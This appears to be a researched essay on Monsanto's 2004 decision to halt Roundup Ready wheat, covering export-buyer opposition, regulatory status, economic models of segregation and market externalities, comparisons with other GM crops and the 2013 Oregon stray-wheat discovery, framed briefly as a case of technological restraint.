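# Monsanto's 2004 decision to shelve Roundup Ready wheat, and what it shows about technological restraint

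## The wheat, its opponents and the decision of May 2004

Roundup Ready wheat is genetically modified (GM), meaning that a gene was inserted into it by laboratory methods. The gene comes from a soil bacterium and lets the plant survive glyphosate, the weedkiller that Monsanto, an American seed and herbicide company, sold as Roundup. Monsanto began technical development in 1997 and halted it on 10 May 2004, before any farmer had grown the crop for sale. No government had banned the wheat. Foreign customers had told North American growers that they would not buy it, and many of those growers had turned against it. Monsanto called its decision a deferral, which left open a return to the project.

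The episode is a possible example of technological restraint, which means not developing or deploying a technology despite having the ability and some incentive to do so. In debates about slowing the development of artificial intelligence, some writers argue that people often leave valuable technologies unused. How much the wheat case supports that argument depends on what Monsanto gave up and why.

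### How the wheat worked

Plants use an enzyme called EPSPS to make certain amino acids they need for growth. Glyphosate binds to the enzyme and stops this process, killing ordinary wheat as well as weeds. Monsanto used a bacterial version of the enzyme, from the CP4 strain of *Agrobacterium*. Glyphosate binds less readily to this version, so a plant that has it keeps making its amino acids after spraying.

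The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) summarised Monsanto's data on the wheat in its *Biotechnology Consultation Note to the File BNF No. 000080* (2004). Monsanto started with a spring wheat called Bobwhite and used *Agrobacterium* to insert a stretch of about 7,000 DNA letters containing two copies of the CP4 gene. Each copy had a different promoter, the piece of DNA that switches a gene on, so that both the leafy and the reproductive parts of the plant would make the enzyme. Monsanto labelled the resulting line MON 71800 and reported that the tolerance lasted through 18 generations and that the grain showed no consistent difference in composition from the unmodified parent.

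The wheat appealed to farmers because they could spray a single broad weedkiller after the crop had come up. Monsanto estimated that yields could rise by 5 to 15 percent. The trade magazine No-Till Farmer reported that one North Dakota grower had told *AgWeek* he spent $40 an acre on chemicals for wheat and only $18 for maize, even counting the technology fees on the maize seed. Other growers thought weeds were a lesser problem in wheat. Kenneth Grafton directed the state experiment station in North Dakota, which was testing the wheat with Monsanto. He expected the crop to help farmers, but said they might value drought tolerance or resistance to fusarium, a damaging fungus, more highly.

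### Why wheat differed from soybeans and maize

North American farmers had quickly taken up GM soybeans, maize, cotton and canola. Pollack (2004) pointed out in the *New York Times* article *Monsanto shelves plans for modified wheat* that those crops go largely into animal feed, clothing and oil, whereas people eat wheat more directly. According to the FDA, only about 13 percent of American wheat grain went to animals, and the average American ate about 143 pounds of wheat flour a year.

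Wheat growers also depended on foreign customers. Alan Tracy, president of U.S. Wheat Associates, which markets American wheat abroad, put exports at about $5 billion a year, or half the crop. Buyers in Europe and Japan had told farmers that they would refuse GM wheat. Some threatened to stop buying American wheat altogether because they did not believe that anyone could keep GM and conventional wheat apart. A 2002 press report, which the campaign site GM Watch reprinted as *Monsanto pulls back on GM wheat*, quoted the head of a large Italian milling company as telling a U.S. Wheat Associates meeting that his firm would "stop buying U.S. or Canadian wheat at once" if the GM crop appeared.

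Such a threat creates what economists call a market externality, in which one grower's choice of seed can drive away other growers' buyers. Monsanto had modified only spring wheat, which farmers sow mainly in the Dakotas, Minnesota, Montana and western Canada. Some of these growers would benefit, as Tracy told Pollack, but the risk to sales worried every wheat producer in the country. Robert Carlson, president of the North Dakota Farmers Union, said farmers had no objection to planting a GM crop if they could find someone to buy it.

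Buyers had been asking for formal assurances for years. From September 1999, the US Department of Agriculture's grain inspection agency, GIPSA, gave exporters who asked a letter stating that no GM wheat was on sale or in commercial production in the United States. GIPSA's *Statement for Non-Transgenic Wheat* (2003) set out how the letters could continue if regulators approved Roundup Ready wheat before Monsanto launched it. Monsanto would have to confirm in writing each year that it had sold no seed for commercial grain and would sell none in the coming season.

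### The opposing coalition

Nine Canadian organisations, six of them representing farmers or rural areas, launched a public campaign against the wheat in 2001. The geographer Emily Eaton identifies three of them as the active core in her 2011 article *Let the Market Decide?*, which draws on 43 interviews with people on all sides. The Canadian Wheat Board, a quasi-state body with a monopoly on exports of western Canadian wheat, feared losing markets and claimed that 80 percent of its customers were concerned. The National Farmers Union and the Saskatchewan Organic Directorate opposed all GM crops. Organic growers had a particular grievance because the spread of GM canola had already made organic canola almost impossible to grow on the prairies.

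The coalition's broadest support came from more conventional bodies, including the general farm organisations of Saskatchewan and Manitoba. These groups accepted genetic modification in principle but wanted Monsanto to wait until three conditions were met. Consumers had to accept the wheat, regulators had to consider the difficulty of growing a second Roundup Ready crop in rotation with canola, and a segregation system had to be in place to keep GM and non-GM grain separate from farm to buyer, with tests to verify the separation. Greenpeace Canada, the Council of Canadians and the Canadian Health Coalition spoke for a more urban public worried about labelling, patents, health and the environment.

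Some farm groups wanted the wheat on the market. The Grain Growers of Canada, the Western Barley Growers Association and the Western Canadian Wheat Growers argued that each farmer should decide, since nobody would have to buy the seed. That argument holds only if the grain can be kept separate at a bearable cost; otherwise, farmers who don't buy the seed may still lose customers. Eaton, who sympathizes with the opponents, thinks the three groups spoke for a fairly narrow range of farmers, though she had no membership figures. She also cites a random survey of prairie farmers by Mauro, McLachlan and Van Acker, in which 83.2 percent disagreed that regulators should permit unconfined release, which was required before the wheat could be sold.

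Canadian regulators did not consider these market worries. In 2001 government scientists noticed a clause in the Canadian Food Inspection Agency's rules that would have let its advisory committees reject a new variety because of the risk to existing markets. Farm groups lobbied the committees to use it. The agency removed the clause in 2002, and an agency official told Eaton that economic effects were outside its mandate. Opponents who objected on market grounds had to lobby politicians and Monsanto instead.

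In the United States, the Center for Food Safety, a campaign group, and the Western Organization of Resource Councils, a network of farmers and ranchers in seven states, petitioned the Department of Agriculture in March 2003 to prevent approval of the wheat. According to the Center for Food Safety's *Pressure Builds Against Genetically Engineered Wheat*, the petitioners wanted an environmental impact statement that would cover lost exports, whether the wheat could be kept separate from other wheat, and stray wheat plants that herbicide might no longer kill. CropChoice reported that twenty-seven organisations, including the Minnesota Farmers Union and the Intertribal Agriculture Council, later endorsed the petition.

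Monsanto met the pressure with commitments. When the Canadian Wheat Board asked it in May 2003 to withdraw its Canadian application, Monsanto Canada (2003) refused, but it listed five conditions that it would satisfy before selling any seed:

- regulatory approval in Canada, the United States and Japan;
- trade approvals, agreed thresholds for GM content or marketing agreements in major export markets;
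- an effective segregation system, with standard sampling and testing;
- a stewardship programme for farmers;
- buyers who would purchase and use the wheat.

The last condition gave customers something close to a veto. Monsanto's published terms did not allow it to launch the wheat while customers refused it, even if every regulator approved.

### What the regulators had decided

No regulator had approved the wheat by 10 May 2004, and none had rejected it.

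| Regulator | Application | Position on 10 May 2004 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Agriculture | December 2002 | No decision; found the petition deficient in June 2003 | Monsanto withdrew the petition |
| US Food and Drug Administration | June 2002, more data in April 2003 | Consultation still open | Closed the consultation on 22 July 2004 |
| US Environmental Protection Agency | 2000 | No decision reported | Monsanto withdrew the submission |
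| Canadian Food Inspection Agency, Health Canada and Pest Management Regulatory Agency | December 2002 | No decision reported | Monsanto withdrew the submissions |
| Prairie committee that recommends new grain varieties | Three years of field tests complete | Monsanto had not asked for a recommendation | None sought |

The Department of Agriculture had found a deficiency in Monsanto's petition, and its review had stalled. In eFeedLink's *Monsanto Plans To Resume USDA GM Wheat Petition This Year* (2003), a company spokeswoman called such deficiencies common and promised a reply by the end of 2003. Early in 2004 the Center for Food Safety noted that Monsanto had not yet resubmitted its petition. Todd Leake of the Dakota Resource Council, one of the farmers' groups that had filed a petition of their own, suggested that the groups' petition had prompted the department's finding. Neither the department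 nor Monsanto would tell reporters what the deficiency was, so his suggestion is hard to check.

The FDA finished its work only because Monsanto asked it to, in a letter of 9 June 2004, a month after the halt. In its file note, the agency recorded Monsanto's conclusion that the wheat was as safe and nutritious as other wheat and, based on the company's data, declared the consultation complete, which is less than an approval. When Monsanto gave up the crop in May, most of the formal hurdles were still ahead. Some people in the wheat business told Pollack they had expected a launch around 2006.

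### The months before the halt

Monsanto had begun to withdraw from parts of the wheat business the previous autumn. In October 2003 it announced plans to leave the European wheat and barley seed trade, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2004), a quarterly report to US securities regulators. Just Food reported that Monsanto wrote off $69 million of goodwill on its global wheat business in the quarter to 30 November. Goodwill is the amount a company has paid for a business beyond the value of its identifiable assets, so the charge shows that Monsanto had lowered its expectations of the wheat businesses it had bought. It does not show what Monsanto expected of Roundup Ready wheat in particular. The quarterly accounts that cover May 2004 contain no further goodwill charge.

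Monsanto Canada announced in its December *Update on status of variety registration process* (2003) that it would not seek a recommendation from the prairie committee in 2004, which ruled out a Canadian launch that year, but that it remained "fully committed to this project". In January 2004 Canada's agriculture department abandoned the GM wheat it had been developing with Monsanto, amid doubts about how well it would sell, according to a news agency report that GM Watch reprinted as *AgCan ends testing of GM wheat developed with Monsanto* (2004). Monsanto was meanwhile pressing American growers for support. In a letter to U.S. Wheat Associates that month, it asked for "a corresponding level of commitment" in winning over consumers and argued that its wheat would be a "pathfinder" for later traits such as disease resistance.

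### Monsanto's stated reasons

On 10 May Monsanto (2004) presented the halt as the result of reviewing its research spending and consulting the wheat industry. Carl Casale, an executive vice president, said that the spring wheat area in the United States and Canada had fallen by nearly 25 percent since 1997, and by more in the districts with costly weed problems that the company had hoped to serve. The company said that the technology was valuable to only some spring wheat growers, and that the industry had not united behind it as other crop industries had. Monsanto had spent less than $5 million of its $500 million research budget on wheat in the 2004 fiscal year, and would move the money to other work, with a new emphasis on maize, cotton and oilseeds. It might return to Roundup Ready wheat when other GM wheat traits approached the market, which it estimated would take four to eight years.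 Casale told reporters that economic opportunity came "first and foremost", according to Rainford of *Agriculture Online*.

The fall in acreage is a sound reason to expect smaller sales, but it does not explain the timing well, because the decline had built up over seven years and less than five months earlier Monsanto had said it was fully committed. The research budget also explains little by itself, since $5 million adds almost nothing to a programme of $500 million, though the small sum does show that the project was cheap to drop. Segregation, testing and the search for willing buyers may have been the larger expenses still to come, but Monsanto published no estimate of those costs.

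Companies write such press releases for investors as well as farmers, and Monsanto used this one to reaffirm its profit forecasts. It had good reason to describe the halt as a sensible use of capital and to play down any defeat. Its figures deserve more trust than its ranking of the reasons, because a listed company takes a legal risk if it misstates numbers to shareholders, while nobody can audit which motive came first. Even so, Monsanto conceded much of what its critics alleged when it cited a "lack of widespread wheat industry alignment", a mild way to describe growers and exporters who did not want the product.

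Monsanto then went further than deferral. The Canadian Wheat Board worried that an approval would unsettle customers even with no seed on sale, so it asked the company to let its Canadian application lapse, according to *CWB suggests registration halt on wheat* (2004) in the Western Producer, a Canadian farm newspaper. U.S. Wheat Associates' *Monsanto Withdraws Roundup Ready Wheat Regulatory Submissions* (2004) reported that by 18 June Monsanto had withdrawn all its submissions worldwide except the one to the FDA. Tracy said this gave "finality" to the decision.

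### Rival explanations

Pollack reported the halt as a concession to American farmers who feared for billions of dollars in exports. Groups that wanted GM wheat to succeed gave much the same account. In The Western Producer's *Monsanto shelves GM wheat* (2004), Daren Coppock of the National Association of Wheat Growers said that the market was not ready and that the industry now had time to prepare it. His account carries some weight because his members favoured the technology and gained no credit from saying that customers had blocked it.

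Campaigners claimed a victory. The Center for Food Safety called the announcement "a full retreat", and Greenpeace, in *Monsanto Drops Genetically Engineered Wheat* (2004), declared a win for the environment, farmers and consumers. Arnold Taylor of the Saskatchewan Organic Directorate thought his group's attempted lawsuit had influenced the debate worldwide. All of them had reason to claim success, since they had members to encourage and further campaigns to run. Monsanto stopped after they protested, but that does not show how much the protests affected its decision.

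Trish Jordan, a spokesperson for Monsanto Canada, acknowledged to the Western Producer that a lack of support from the farm community, voiced by groups like the wheat board, had played a part in the decision. She said pressure from Greenpeace, the Council of Canadians and the National Farmers Union had played no part. A company has an interest in denying that activists can influence it, so her admission about farmers is better evidence than her denial about campaigners.

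The denial could also be true of direct pressure even if activists played an important indirect role. Schurman and Munro's *Fighting for the Future of Food*, a history of the movement against agricultural biotechnology, describes how activists changed public perceptions of GM products and closed markets to them. If they are right, campaigners helped make European and Asian buyers wary, which alarmed farmers, and the farmers' alarm became a commercial problem for Monsanto. Eaton puts more weight on the farmers' collective action and writes that Monsanto "conceded to the widespread opposition" on the prairies. She developed her account in the book *Growing Resistance*, which Winston (2013), in *Grappling with Grain*, praised for its uncommonly deep look at Canadian farm culture but found polemical. Her interviewees included Monsanto Canada, but her article uses the interviews mainly to examine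 how each side argued about market choice, and it cites the company's press release for its motives.

There is less testimony from the executives who made the decision. Robert Fraley, a leading Monsanto scientist who later became its chief technology officer, recorded an oral history of more than two and a half hours in 2020. The abstract of *An Interview with Robert Fraley* (Abraham Lincoln Presidential Library, 2020) covers two disputed internal decisions, on licensing traits to competitors and on buying seed companies, but does not mention wheat.

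In the week of the halt, Monsanto's Jordan told Ungar, in *Monsanto pulls Canada wheat plans*, that the company would start no work on a second wheat trait until a first was on the market. She added: "Maybe somebody else will be treated differently than we were treated as a company." In January Monsanto had offered its own wheat as the one that would clear the way for other traits, but by May it preferred to let another firm go first. Its rival Syngenta was developing a fusarium-resistant wheat but did not expect to reach the market until late in the decade.

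## Buyer surveys and economic models made before the decision

The farmers who feared losing sales had evidence to cite. Marketing bodies in both countries had asked foreign buyers about GM wheat, and most of the answers were discouraging. Agricultural economists had estimated what lost buyers would cost, but they disagreed over whether growers would end up worse off. This was largely because they made different assumptions about how many buyers would leave and how cheaply handlers could keep GM and conventional wheat apart.

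### What the buyers said

In August 2002, U.S. Wheat Associates asked Asian buyers, millers and users about Roundup Ready wheat. The Iowa State University economist Robert Wisner reported the results in his 2003 study of export risks, *Market Risks of Genetically Modified Wheat*. Every Chinese, Korean and Japanese representative refused to buy or use the wheat, as did 82 percent of the Taiwanese buyers and 78 percent of the South Asians. The Japanese said that approval by either the Japanese or the U.S. government would make no difference. Asian buyers also said they would reject conventional wheat containing even small amounts of GM wheat.

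U.S. Wheat Associates cautioned that the survey could not show how much trade was at stake, because it did not weight the answers by how much each firm bought. The group added, however, that the Japanese and Korean respondents spoke for very large organisations. Wisner cited one other report of Japanese opinion, which was also second-hand. A Nebraska farm leader who had travelled to Japan with the state's governor in June 2003 said officials there had made it "pretty clear" that they did not want GM crops for food.

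Antonio Costato ran Grandi Molini Italiani, Italy's largest wheat miller, which used about 52 million bushels of grain a year. He said the firm would probably have to avoid whole countries or regions known to grow GM wheat, because of the risk of accidental mixing. Rank Hovis, Britain's largest flour miller, bought about 18 million bushels of North American wheat a year and said it would have to stop buying it unless British consumers changed their minds.

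The Canadian figures rose over time, though they did not all measure the same thing. The Western Producer's *Seed growers see little good in GM wheat* (2002) reported that farmers at a meeting in Saskatoon heard several objections to GM wheat, including that two thirds of Canada's grain customers did not want it. In March 2004 the Canadian Wheat Board (2004) announced that customers who bought 87 percent of its wheat now required a guarantee that the wheat was not GM, up from 82 percent two years before. Customers in 35 of the 53 countries on its list required one, including the ten largest markets for its main spring wheat. Nigeria, Bangladesh and Iran were among those that did not. The board's chairman, Ken Ritter, said the resistant markets included every market where the board usually earned a premium.

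A demand for a guarantee is weaker than a refusal to buy, but people often confused the two. In September 2003 a member of the Canadian parliament described the 82 percent as customers who "do not want to use" GM wheat, according to the record at openparliament.ca. Colin Carter, an economist at the University of California, later disputed the board's figure of 80 percent, according to eFeedLink's *Economist says North America losing out by shunning GM wheat* (2006). The board was campaigning against the crop, so it had a reason to present its customers' wishes in the strongest form.

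### How well a refusal predicts behaviour

There are good reasons to treat these answers with some caution. No GM wheat was on sale, so a buyer lost nothing by refusing it or by asking for a certificate that exporters could easily supply. The questions, as reported, also included no price, and a miller who refuses GM wheat at the usual price might accept it at a discount. The journalist Ingeborg Boyens raised this possibility for poorer countries in *The Wal-Mart-ization of Wheat* (2006), her review of a book by Carter, Derek Berwald and Al Loyns.

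But a refusal could also have understated the damage. Costato's threat covered conventional wheat from any region that grew the GM kind, so a grower who never planted GM wheat could still lose Costato as a customer. Millers also had to satisfy retailers, and several large European chains already kept GM ingredients out of their own brands. Low prices had not always overcome such objections. India and several African countries had rejected American food aid that contained GM maize or that they suspected of containing it.

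Wisner relied heavily on maize, the closest precedent. American growers had lost a European maize market worth at least $200 million a year. Sales to South Korea, which had taken 315 million bushels in 1994–95, were only 10 million late in the 2002–03 season. Wisner conceded that he could not say how much of the Korean loss was due to genetic modification, because China was selling non-GM maize there. He expected wheat to fare worse because many countries would label the bread and pasta made from it and buyers could find other suppliers. The United States grew about 8 percent of the world's wheat, compared with 40 percent or more of its maize and soybeans. Importers first faced an actual case of stray GM wheat from an American farm in 2013.

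### Wisner's forecast of lost exports

Wisner first released his findings in March 2003, in a $15,000 study, according to Reuters' *Biotech wheat may cut US exports in half* (2003). The Western Organization of Resource Councils (WORC), which was petitioning against the wheat, had commissioned it. Economists at three universities commented on drafts of the October version, which explained its assumptions in enough detail for readers to check them.

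He assumed three levels of loss over the first two to six years, rather than estimating how many buyers would leave, and calculated what each level would do to prices. In all three, the European Union would stop buying. The levels differed in how much trade American growers would lose in other countries that labelled GM food or seemed likely to.

| Wisner's scenario | Trade lost in other labelling countries | Total loss of hard red spring wheat exports | Fall in farm price |
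|---|---|---|---|
| I | 40% | 43% | 33% |
| II | 25% | 33% | 32% |
| III, with certified non-GM wheat at 45 cents a bushel extra | 50% | 52% | 35% |

The price falls are nearly identical because they all reach the same floor, the price at which wheat is fed to livestock. People do not eat much more bread when wheat gets cheaper, and Wisner assumed that a 10 percent price cut would raise domestic food use of spring wheat by only 3 percent. American millers therefore could not absorb the unsold exports, and the price would drop until farmers used the surplus as feed. On that assumption, losing the European Union alone, which took 16 percent of exports, would have brought the price close to the floor. Wisner's price forecast therefore did not depend on many Asian buyers leaving. His forecast of lost exports depended on them much more, and the main evidence about them was a survey that did not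 account for how much each one bought.

Wisner extended the forecast to growers who would have had no GM variety to plant. Durum, the wheat used for pasta, passed through the same elevators as spring wheat and went mostly to Europe and North Africa. He predicted that durum would lose 71 to 87 percent of its exports and that its price would fall by 32 percent. The price of white wheat from the Pacific Northwest would fall by 26 percent because it shared port facilities with spring wheat.

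The third scenario is the least convincing. A certified supply gives buyers an additional choice, yet Wisner assumed that more of them would leave than in the scenarios without one. He reasoned that the extra cost would encourage foreign farmers to grow more non-GM wheat. That could happen, but it doesn't explain why buyers who were content with uncertified wheat would also leave. He also counted the fall in price but not any savings on weed control. WORC's later update, *Potential Market Impacts from Commercializing Round-Up Ready® Wheat*, put the exports at risk at 25 to 50 percent. In it, WORC wrote that the resistance Wisner had documented forced Monsanto to postpone the wheat. But the Asian survey and Costato's warning predate Wisner's study, so Monsanto did not need the study to learn of them.

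### The argument for waiting

Hartley Furtan, Richard Gray and J. J. Holzman of the University of Saskatchewan counted both benefits and losses. Their department completed four studies in early 2002 on farm costs, segregation, export markets and the overall result for producers. According to SeedQuest's *New studies completed on economics of herbicide-tolerant wheat* (2002), a farm research foundation partly funded the work on farm effects.

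The Western Producer's *GM wheat's profitability rejected* (2002) gave the main figures, in Canadian dollars. Roundup Ready wheat would earn a grower $6.67 an acre more than conventional wheat. If nobody segregated it, ten export markets would close, including Japan, Italy, Britain and Algeria, and the Wheat Board's growers would lose $185 million in sales, or 8.5 percent of their revenue. The average price would fall by $13.95 a tonne, or about 38 cents a bushel, and the price of the best wheat would fall more than twice as much as that of the poorest. On land that yields 35 bushels an acre, a 38-cent drop would cost a grower about $13 an acre, twice the $6.67 gain. On these figures, growers would have lost money even if all of them had adopted the crop.

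The economists built on this work in *The Optimal Time to License a Biotech "Lemon"* (Furtan, Gray and Holzman, 2003). In economics, a "lemon" is a product whose poor quality is hidden from buyers, such as a bad used car. When buyers cannot tell good cars from bad, they pay less for all of them. Similarly, GM wheat would lower the price of all wheat if buyers who disliked it could not tell it apart. The paper also accounted for stray wheat plants that survive glyphosate, which would raise future herbicide bills, even for farmers who had never bought the seed.

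To decide when a government should license such a crop, they used real options theory, a method borrowed from finance. A government that waits can still license the wheat next year, but it cannot recall the genes once they have spread. Waiting has value because the government may learn in the meantime whether buyers will drop their objections or segregation will get cheaper. It should license the wheat only when the expected gain exceeds the value of keeping the choice open.

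The result depended on whose income the government counted. *The Optimal Time to License an Irreversible Biotechnology*, by Furtan, Gray and Holzman, valued the technology's future earnings at $175 to $300 an acre, as much as many western Canadian farmers' cropland was worth. Growers did better by waiting, because Monsanto could take much of that gain in fees while growers bore the market loss. If the government also counted the seed company's revenue, the case for waiting was weaker, unless farmers had a competing technology. They might soon have one in Clearfield, a herbicide-tolerant wheat that breeders had developed by conventional means. It would earn growers $4.59 an acre, more than two thirds of the Roundup Ready gain, without putting off buyers who objected to GM wheat.

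### What segregation would cost

Wilson and Dahl (2002), in *Costs and Risks of Testing and Segregating GM Wheat*, thought that handlers could keep GM wheat out of other shipments at a reasonable cost. Every forecast of a general price fall assumes that they cannot. Both worked at North Dakota State University, with funding from the US Department of Agriculture and the state's wheat commission. They modeled grain moving from the farm to a local elevator, a port and an importer, and looked for the cheapest places to test it. The model allowed for faulty tests and for farmers who misreported what they had grown.

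With 20 percent of the crop GM, the best plan was to test every fifth load leaving the local elevator and every load going onto a ship. This cost 3.36 cents per non-GM bushel, including a payment to sellers for the risk of rejection, and importers would turn away 1.75 percent of shipments. The cost rose as buyers tolerated less GM grain in a non-GM shipment, from 1.45 cents at a tolerance of 5 percent to 4.25 cents at 0.5 percent, and no amount of testing could guarantee a shipment with none.

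Wisner's figure of 45 cents is more than thirteen times as high. He took 24 cents from an Illinois survey of elevators that handled specialty maize and added 21 cents of his own for further testing, rejected cargoes and the loss of cheap bulk rail rates. As a check, he cited the Tokyo Grain Exchange, where non-GM soybeans cost $1.03 a bushel more than GM soybeans in December 2002. He argued that competition would have removed such a gap if keeping the two apart cost only a few cents.

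Much of the difference comes from what each study counted. Eighteen of Wisner's 45 cents are a premium paid to farmers, which is a cost to buyers but income for them. Wilson and Dahl left out farmers' longer hauls and waiting times and, as Wisner pointed out, apparently assumed that elevators already had separate equipment. The Saskatchewan group's estimate fell between the two, at C$4.88 a tonne, or about 13 cents a bushel, for sending GM wheat to a designated terminal. The group found that growers would benefit only if segregation cost 4 to 8 cents and buyers tolerated about 5 percent GM content.

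The tolerance condition was harder to meet than the cost condition. Japan required labels only above 5 percent, but its buyers had told U.S. Wheat Associates that they would not accept even traces. The European Union was about to set its threshold at 0.9 percent for approved crops, but Furtan said its tolerance for GM wheat was then zero. If buyers held to their stated limits, cheap testing could not have kept them as customers.

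### Economists who thought the rejection was the loss

Other economists published their analyses after Monsanto had stopped. Johnson, Lin and Vocke (2005), in *Economic and welfare impacts of commercializing a herbicide-tolerant, biotech wheat*, asked under what conditions buyers' resistance could outweigh the benefits. They modelled consumers who accepted GM wheat separately from those who avoided it, and included producers and taxpayers. Taxpayers mattered because some American farm payments rose when crop prices fell. Wisner had expected these payments to cover only part of the spring wheat growers' loss, since one of the payments depended on the average price of all wheat.

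Berwald, Carter and Gruère (2006), in *Rejecting New Technology*, argued that North America had given up "substantial economic rents", meaning profits above the normal return. Carter separately put Canada's loss at US$200 million a year, from lower yields and more expensive weed control. An economist who gave evidence to a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca) noted that Carter and the Saskatchewan group had reached opposite conclusions, and called consumer acceptance the key issue. Carter believed that the Wheat Board had exaggerated its customers' opposition, in which case few lost sales would offset farmers' gains.

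Berwald and colleagues blamed Canadian regulation for the decision. They argued that Canada's strict rules for new varieties "acted as a veto" over the whole project because Monsanto had promised American growers to launch the wheat in both countries or neither. The promise helps explain how Canadian opposition could stop an American launch, but "veto" overstates what regulators did. They had not rejected the wheat, and they had removed the rule that would have let them consider markets.

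### Why individual farmers might have planted it anyway

Growers as a group can lose money from a crop that many of them would choose to plant. In an invented example, they sow 10 million acres of wheat, and each acre yields 35 bushels. A third of the area switches to the GM variety and gains $12 an acre, or $40 million in all. Some foreign buyers then leave, and the price of all 350 million bushels falls by 30 cents a bushel. Growers lose $105 million from the lower price, which leaves them $65 million worse off overall. They would break even if the price fell by about 11 cents.

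A 30-cent price cut costs every grower $10.50 an acre, but those who adopt the new wheat still finish $1.50 an acre ahead, so only those who don't adopt it end up worse off. This would divide farmers much as the real dispute did, with some groups demanding the right to choose and others asking Monsanto to wait.

Now suppose that the price falls by 40 cents. The cut costs $14 an acre, so even the adopters lose. Each of them would still plant the GM wheat, because one farm's choice barely affects the market price, and a farmer who held back would lose the $12 gain and suffer the same price cut. Farmers who disliked the crop could decline to buy the seed, but that would not bring the buyers back. Because of this market externality, individual purchasing decisions might not have stopped the crop once Monsanto had put the seed on sale, even if most growers wished it had never appeared, so growers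 had to refuse together before the launch.

Good segregation would change these incentives. If buyers could reliably get non-GM wheat, the discount would fall mainly on GM grain, and each farmer would weigh it against the savings on weed control. Without segregation, countries faced a choice similar to farmers'. *Regulatory Approval Decisions in the Presence of Market Externalities* (Furtan, Gray and Holzman, 2005) compared the results if Canada, the United States, both or neither approved the wheat. It found that lost export markets would remove any advantage for growers in the country that approved it first. Growers would lose, while consumers and the biotechnology company would gain.

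### Why the growers' loss mattered to Monsanto

That last result makes it harder to explain the decision by the growers' losses. Monsanto would have collected fees from the farmers who adopted the wheat, and would not have paid for the fall in the price other farmers received. On seed sales alone, it might have profited from a launch that hurt growers overall.

Monsanto had promised not to sell seed without a working segregation system and willing buyers. It could secure neither alone, because both required the cooperation of elevators, exporters and bodies such as U.S. Wheat Associates, whose members feared the price fall. Monsanto spokeswoman Trish Jordan acknowledged this in 2002, telling The Western Producer that the company realised the wheat would fail unless it benefited everyone in the system, including farmers.

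A launch could also have exposed Monsanto to claims for damages, and a successful claim would have made it bear part of the growers' losses. StarLink, a GM maize that American regulators had not approved for human food, grew on less than 1 percent of the country's maize area in 2000. It still got into the food supply, forcing processors to shut plants and recall products, and the lawsuits over who should pay were still running when Wisner wrote. He noted that nobody had settled who would be liable if GM wheat caused another farmer to lose a sale.

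Monsanto also sold seed and herbicide for other crops, sometimes to the same farmers, so a dispute over wheat could have hurt those sales. That motive is plausible but harder to document, because in its announcement Monsanto emphasized the shrinking spring wheat area and its own research budget.

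## Other crops and later events as tests of the explanation

If the fear of lost buyers stopped Roundup Ready wheat, other GM crops with reluctant buyers should also have run into trouble. Monsanto put glyphosate tolerance into several crops, which allows a rough comparison. It also sold and later dropped a GM potato that resisted insects rather than weedkiller.

### Crops that reached the market and crops that did not

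The export shares below are approximate and describe the years around 2000.

| Crop | Main use | Share exported | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soybeans (US) | Animal feed and oil | Over a third as whole beans, more as meal and oil | On sale from 1996; now nearly the whole crop |
| Maize (US) | Animal feed, later also ethanol | About a fifth | On sale from 1998; now most of the crop |
| Canola (Canada) | Cooking oil, with meal for feed | Most of the crop | On sale from the mid-1990s; soon most of the crop |
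| Alfalfa (US) | Hay for livestock | A few percent | On sale from 2005; a court stopped new planting from 2007 to 2011 |
| Sugar beet (US) | Refined sugar | Almost none as sugar | Sugar buyers held it back around 2001; farmers planted it widely from 2008 |
| Potatoes (US and Canada) | Eaten directly | A small share, mainly frozen fries | On sale from 1996; Monsanto withdrew them in 2001 |
| Wheat (US) | Eaten directly | About half | Halted in 2004, before any sale |

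Export dependence alone does not explain the pattern. Canadian farmers exported most of their canola and still adopted GM canola within a few years. In Argentina, a more extreme case, the soybean industry is almost entirely export-oriented and practically all soybeans are GM, according to Yankelevich (2025) in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture. Conversely, Monsanto gave up GM potatoes although few potatoes left North America.

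The crop's use fits the outcomes better. Monsanto dropped the two crops that people eat directly, while the feed and oil crops succeeded. Wheat farmers said they were reluctant to use GM seed because people eat wheat directly, according to KSL's *USDA: Genetically modified wheat found in Montana* (2014). Sugar beet is a partial exception. People eat the sugar, but refining removes almost all the DNA and protein, so sugar from a GM beet is chemically the same as any other. American sweet makers still resisted the first GM beets. Once the sugar companies stopped objecting, growers switched almost completely within about two years.

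Domestic buyers can also stop a GM crop, as they did with Monsanto's NewLeaf potatoes, which made a bacterial protein that kills the Colorado potato beetle. Around 2000, McDonald's and several large makers of fries and crisps told their suppliers that they did not want GM potatoes. These few companies bought so much of the crop that their refusal was enough to make Monsanto close the business the following year. The comparison supports the broader explanation that a GM crop fails when its main buyers, foreign or domestic, refuse it and can easily get a substitute. The main reluctant buyers of wheat were abroad because half the crop was exported.

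Seven crops are too few to separate this explanation from others. Soybeans, maize and canola went on sale before European retailers and governments turned against GM food in the late 1990s, so they may have succeeded partly because they were early. Alfalfa and sugar beet came later and also succeeded, but neither depended on selling a recognisably GM food abroad. The benefits to farmers also differed. Weeds are a costly problem in sugar beet, while NewLeaf potatoes had to compete with a new insecticide that controlled the same beetle. The list also leaves out any crop that Monsanto quietly abandoned early on, perhaps for reasons unrelated to buyers.

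### The Oregon discovery

In spring 2013 a farmer in eastern Oregon sprayed glyphosate on an 80-acre field before planting, and some stray wheat plants survived. A scientist at Oregon State University found signs of glyphosate tolerance in samples. On 3 May the scientist alerted the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), the branch of the Department of Agriculture that regulates GM plants. APHIS identified the wheat as MON 71800, the line Monsanto had shelved nine years earlier.

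The Congressional Research Service's *Unapproved Genetically Modified Wheat Discovered in Oregon and Montana* (2014) reports that Monsanto had grown the wheat in about 100 field trials in 16 states between 1998 and 2005, but that APHIS had never approved a trial on that field. Investigators found none of the GM wheat in samples from 100 businesses that had sold or bought the same certified seed, or in samples from the farmer's own harvests. APHIS concluded that the plants were confined to one field on one farm and that none of the wheat had entered commerce.

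The USDA never learned how the genetically engineered wheat found in Oregon got there. Its investigation took 16 months and produced a 12,842-page report, according to Agri-Pulse's *USDA stumped in probe into unauthorized GE wheat found in Oregon* (2014). The plants' genetic make-up suggested that they came from a wheat breeding programme. Monsanto's Robert Fraley had speculated in 2013 that someone had planted them as sabotage, but the investigators declined to endorse that theory, according to NPR's *GMO wheat investigation closed but another one opens* (2014).

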